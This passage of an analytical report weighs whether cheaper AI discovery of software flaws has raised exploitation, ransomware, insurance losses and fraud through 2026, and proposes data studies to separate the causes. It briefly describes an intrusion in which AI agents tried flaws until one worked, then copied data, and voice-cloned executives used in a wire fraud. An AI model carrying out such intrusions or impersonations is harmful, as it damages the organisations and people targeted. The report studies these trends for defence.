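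Two other companies' counts are closer to VulnCheck's. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports that known exploited vulnerabilities grew by 13% in the first half of the year. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter. At that pace, the yearly total would be 172, 18% more than the 146 that Rapid7 (2026) counted in 2025. The 2025 count was double the 2024 count of 71, so by this measure the steepest rise came before Mythos Preview.

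| Company's count | What it includes | Latest period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age with their first evidence of attack | January–June 2026 | 10% above the previous six months |
| Cisco Talos | Known exploited vulnerabilities | January–June 2026 | Up 13% |
| Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited within the period | January–August 2026 | About 70% above the 2025 monthly average |
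| Rapid7 | Newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | July–September 2026 | About 18% above the 2025 quarterly average |

All four companies sell security products or services. Rapid7 reports an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation, while VulnCheck reports a median of 80 days, because they define the flaws they count differently. VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers began exploiting years after publication. Rapid7 tracks serious new flaws, and when attackers exploit one of these, they usually do so within a week.

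### More break-ins, and more of them through flaws

A rise in exploited flaws wouldn't matter much if attackers were only switching from stolen credentials. The best recent evidence on whether they are is the *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) from Beazley Security, a security firm linked to the insurer Beazley. Ransomware incidents reported to the firm rose 38% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Where investigators could tell how the attackers got in, the share of cases that began with an exploited flaw doubled from 14% to 28%, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 67% to 47%.

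The underlying incident counts don't look like substitution, even though these shares do. Suppose there were 100 incidents in the second quarter and therefore 138 in the third, and that the shares apply to all of them.

| How attackers got in | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 14 | 39 |
| Stolen credentials | 67 | 65 |
| Other | 19 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 138 |

Break-ins with stolen credentials hardly fell, while break-ins through software flaws nearly tripled and accounted for about two-thirds of the overall increase. The total would have stayed level if attackers had only switched methods. The flaws were often in software that companies run on their own servers, such as systems for building software or analysing data. Experts had less reason to examine this software than browsers or phones, so the pattern is consistent with the argument that these systems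 used to be safer because few people looked for flaws in them.

These figures cover only one firm over two quarters. Beazley Security doesn't give the number of cases, and reports to it would also rise if it gained clients. A few serious flaws in popular server software could produce such a quarter by chance. The figures also don't show who found the flaws, or how. The firm does say that attackers are comparing old and new versions of patched code to find out what changed. They have many fixes to examine. Microsoft shipped more than 900 in September, when 50 to 150 used to be normal, and Oracle's July update contained 1,448.

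Exploiting flaws was also becoming a more common way to break in before the big AI searches. According to TechIntelPro's *IBM X-Force 2026* (2026), it was already the most common method in 2025, accounting for 40% of the incidents IBM observed. IBM attributed a 44% rise in attacks on internet-facing applications mainly to missing login controls, which attackers don't need AI to find.

Ransomware victims have increased by every count, but this trend, too, began before AI made discovery easier. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of victims named on gangs' websites rose 46% in 2025, from 6,034 to 8,835. Flashpoint's report on the first half of 2026 put the rise at 45%. Beazley Security counted 2,798 victims in the third quarter, 66% more than a year earlier. The increase may be accelerating, although the companies monitor different sites and all depend on what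 criminals choose to post.

Gangs also mostly name victims who haven't paid, so these lists get longer when fewer victims pay. This bias has probably grown, since Chainalysis estimated that the share who paid fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025. If gangs attacked 100 organisations each year and named everyone who refused, the number named would have nearly doubled, from 36 to 71, with no increase in attacks. Sophos saw no such fall in payments, so the real effect may be much smaller, but the bias could account for a good part of the 46%. This effect can't explain the rise in incidents that clients reported directly to Beazley Security.

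Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about cyber incidents in June and again in September, and Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable rise in the share affected. Epoch doesn't sell security products, and its respondents had no reason to exaggerate. But a poll of individuals is a poor way to detect attacks on companies, and it would miss a small change even among individuals.

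Estimates of AI's part in attacks range from none to a quarter, again because definitions differ. Pogorelec reports that 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter described AI playing an operational role. This is a share of published reports, not of incidents. In a survey for IBM of 602 organisations that had suffered a breach, summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird, AI-driven attacks made up a quarter of malicious incidents, and deepfake impersonation was the largest group. Neither figure measures the use of AI to discover flaws. An attacker who used a model to find a flaw and then exploited it by hand might leave no sign of AI.

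Reports from the last two months describe attacks becoming more automated. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) says attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks. Beazley Security investigated an intrusion in which AI agents tried several flaws until one worked, then moved through the network and copied data. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks warned in early December that security teams would have to reorganise to handle the work. Palo Alto Networks sells help with this work. No one has yet published figures on how common such attacks are.

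### What insurers have paid for

Insurance claims come closer to measuring realized harm than any count of flaws or victims. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) covers claims from January 2024 to June 2026, mostly from large companies, with average revenue of about $2 billion. As far as Resilience could tell, none of the claims in the first half of 2026 involved a flaw that a frontier AI model had discovered. The losses it attributed to software flaws came from devices that somebody had failed to update.

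Resilience emphasises that deception, such as phishing and impersonation, grew from 17.7% of losses to 85.3% in two years, and suggests that AI has made it more convincing. But deception's share could also have risen because other losses fell. To check, we can multiply the number of claims per 100 policies, the percentage of claims that led to a loss, and the average loss, all of which Resilience also publishes. This gives total losses per 100 policies, which we can then split by cause.

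| Half-year | Losses per 100 policies | From deception | From software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | $2.6 million | $470,000 | $20,000 |
| July–December 2024 | $2.5 million | $1.0 million | $640,000 |
| January–June 2025 | $1.9 million | $900,000 | $310,000 |
| July–December 2025 | $1.2 million | $920,000 | $120,000 |
| January–June 2026 | $730,000 | $630,000 | $50,000 |

Among Resilience's clients, losses from deception were a third higher in early 2026 than in early 2024, but about 40% below their peak in late 2024. Deception's share of losses grew mainly because clients stopped losing money through attacks on their suppliers, which had caused 81.5% of losses in early 2024. Losses from software flaws fell by more than 90% from their peak over 18 months, while the number of published flaws rose sharply.

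The last row will probably grow, because the full cost of a claim can take a year or more to emerge. Insurers also turn away companies with poor security, so their clients may be the last to suffer from cheaper attacks. The figures end in June, just before the quarter in which Beazley Security saw ransomware surge. The figures are still good evidence that cheaper discovery hadn't produced a wave of large corporate losses by the middle of 2026.

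In IBM's survey, by contrast, the average cost of a breach rose 12% to $4.99 million. Those breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026, too early for Mythos Preview to have affected them.

A single event can also dominate loss totals for the whole economy. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent incidents as signs of the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity, among them a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That is nearly twice what Chainalysis estimated thieves took from the whole cryptocurrency industry in 2025. The list doesn't give a cause for the loss, and it mixes break-ins with outages, including one that followed a router upgrade. Until investigators know whether the Binance loss began with a software flaw, a deceived employee or something else, a doubling of losses in 2026 would be weak evidence about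 the effect of discovery.

### Fraud, where AI made imitation cheap earlier

Fraud has a longer record, because ChatGPT made convincing text nearly free in November 2022, and cloned voices soon followed. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, which at first appears consistent with cheap attack tools increasing harm.

AI doesn't explain the timing of these losses well. The FBI's report for 2022 put that year's losses at $10.3 billion, almost all of it from before ChatGPT was released. Losses grew by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, and by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Even if AI had caused all the growth after 2022, it would account for less than two-thirds of the increase since 2020. Losses would almost certainly have grown somewhat without AI, so its actual share must be smaller.

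The types of fraud that grew fastest also suggest causes other than AI. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. The FBI recorded $2.7 billion of these losses in 2022 and $2.8 billion in 2024, a small rise for a fraud that free, fluent text should help a great deal. Losses from investment fraud, often a fake cryptocurrency scheme, rose from about $0.3 billion in 2020 to $3.3 billion in 2022 and $6.6 billion in 2024. These scammers may spend weeks chatting with each victim, and chatbots can help with that, but the tenfold rise from 2020 to 2022 came before chatbots were any good. The criminals already had workers to write the messages, and cryptocurrency let them take payments that no bank could reverse.

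Complaints to the FBI rose by less than a tenth between 2020 and 2024, while reported losses quadrupled. If AI had mainly helped scammers reach more people, complaints would probably have risen much more. The average loss per complaint rose from about $5,000 to about $19,000. That could reflect better-tailored scams, which AI makes easier to produce, but it could also reflect richer victims, larger cryptocurrency holdings or a greater tendency to report big losses. The figures also omit the many victims who never file a complaint.

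Surveys avoid that problem. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), 17% of American adults said they had ever lost money to a scam, including people who later got it back. But because that figure covers their whole lives, a single survey can't show whether scams have become more common since 2022.

Individual cases show that voice cloning works. Resilience describes a finance chief who wired money for an urgent acquisition after an audio call in which AI-generated voices imitated the chief executive and a well-known lawyer. The bank recovered the full amount before anyone could launder it, so the criminals failed at the last step, much as thieves with stolen bank passwords used to.

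AI has probably added to fraud, but most of the fivefold rise has other explanations. Four years after imitation became easy, no one can yet say how much of the rise is due to AI. Public models have been able to find serious browser flaws for only about five months, so the lack of a clear effect on losses is weak evidence that there won't be one.

### Data that could separate the causes

The most useful study would copy Rollins's comparison of Kia and Hyundai thefts with thefts of other makes. For software, researchers could run the same public model on many products and record which ones have serious flaws that it finds cheaply. They would then compare organisations that use those products with similar organisations that use the others, before and after the model's release. They would count all break-ins and losses at each organisation, whatever the method of attack. If the number of exploited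 flaws rises but total break-ins don't, attackers have only switched methods.

Insurers hold much of this information, since they know what software many of their clients run and what each attack cost, but a single insurer might have too few losses to detect a change. In early 2026, Resilience had about 1.6 claims with a loss per 100 policies. If one in ten losses begins with an exploited flaw, an insurer with 5,000 policies and the same claim rate would have about eight such losses in six months. A 50% rise, to 12, could easily happen by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the insurer would need about 78 such losses in the first period, and so roughly 50,000 policies. Several insurers would have to pool their records and wait for the claims to settle.

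Investigators could also use Anthropic's public ledger to learn whether attackers find flaws themselves or take them from published fixes. The ledger contains 1,611 findings, most of which don't yet have a CVE entry. Attackers who start using a listed flaw before anyone has released a fix or described the flaw probably found it independently, while those who start only afterwards probably learned of it from the fix. A rising share of independent finds would suggest that cheaper discovery is helping attackers directly, whereas attacks based on published fixes would be a reason for faster updates. Software makers could add dated records of the flaws they find internally, sealed until each fix is released.

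Only AI companies can directly see attackers' searches for new flaws. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) classifies the techniques attempted by users of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. To judge the harm, it would help to know how many of these users were looking for new flaws, how many succeeded, and whether the organisations they targeted later reported a break-in. Matching the account records to victims would require AI companies, investigators and insurers to cooperate, and would still miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, where no company keeps a log.
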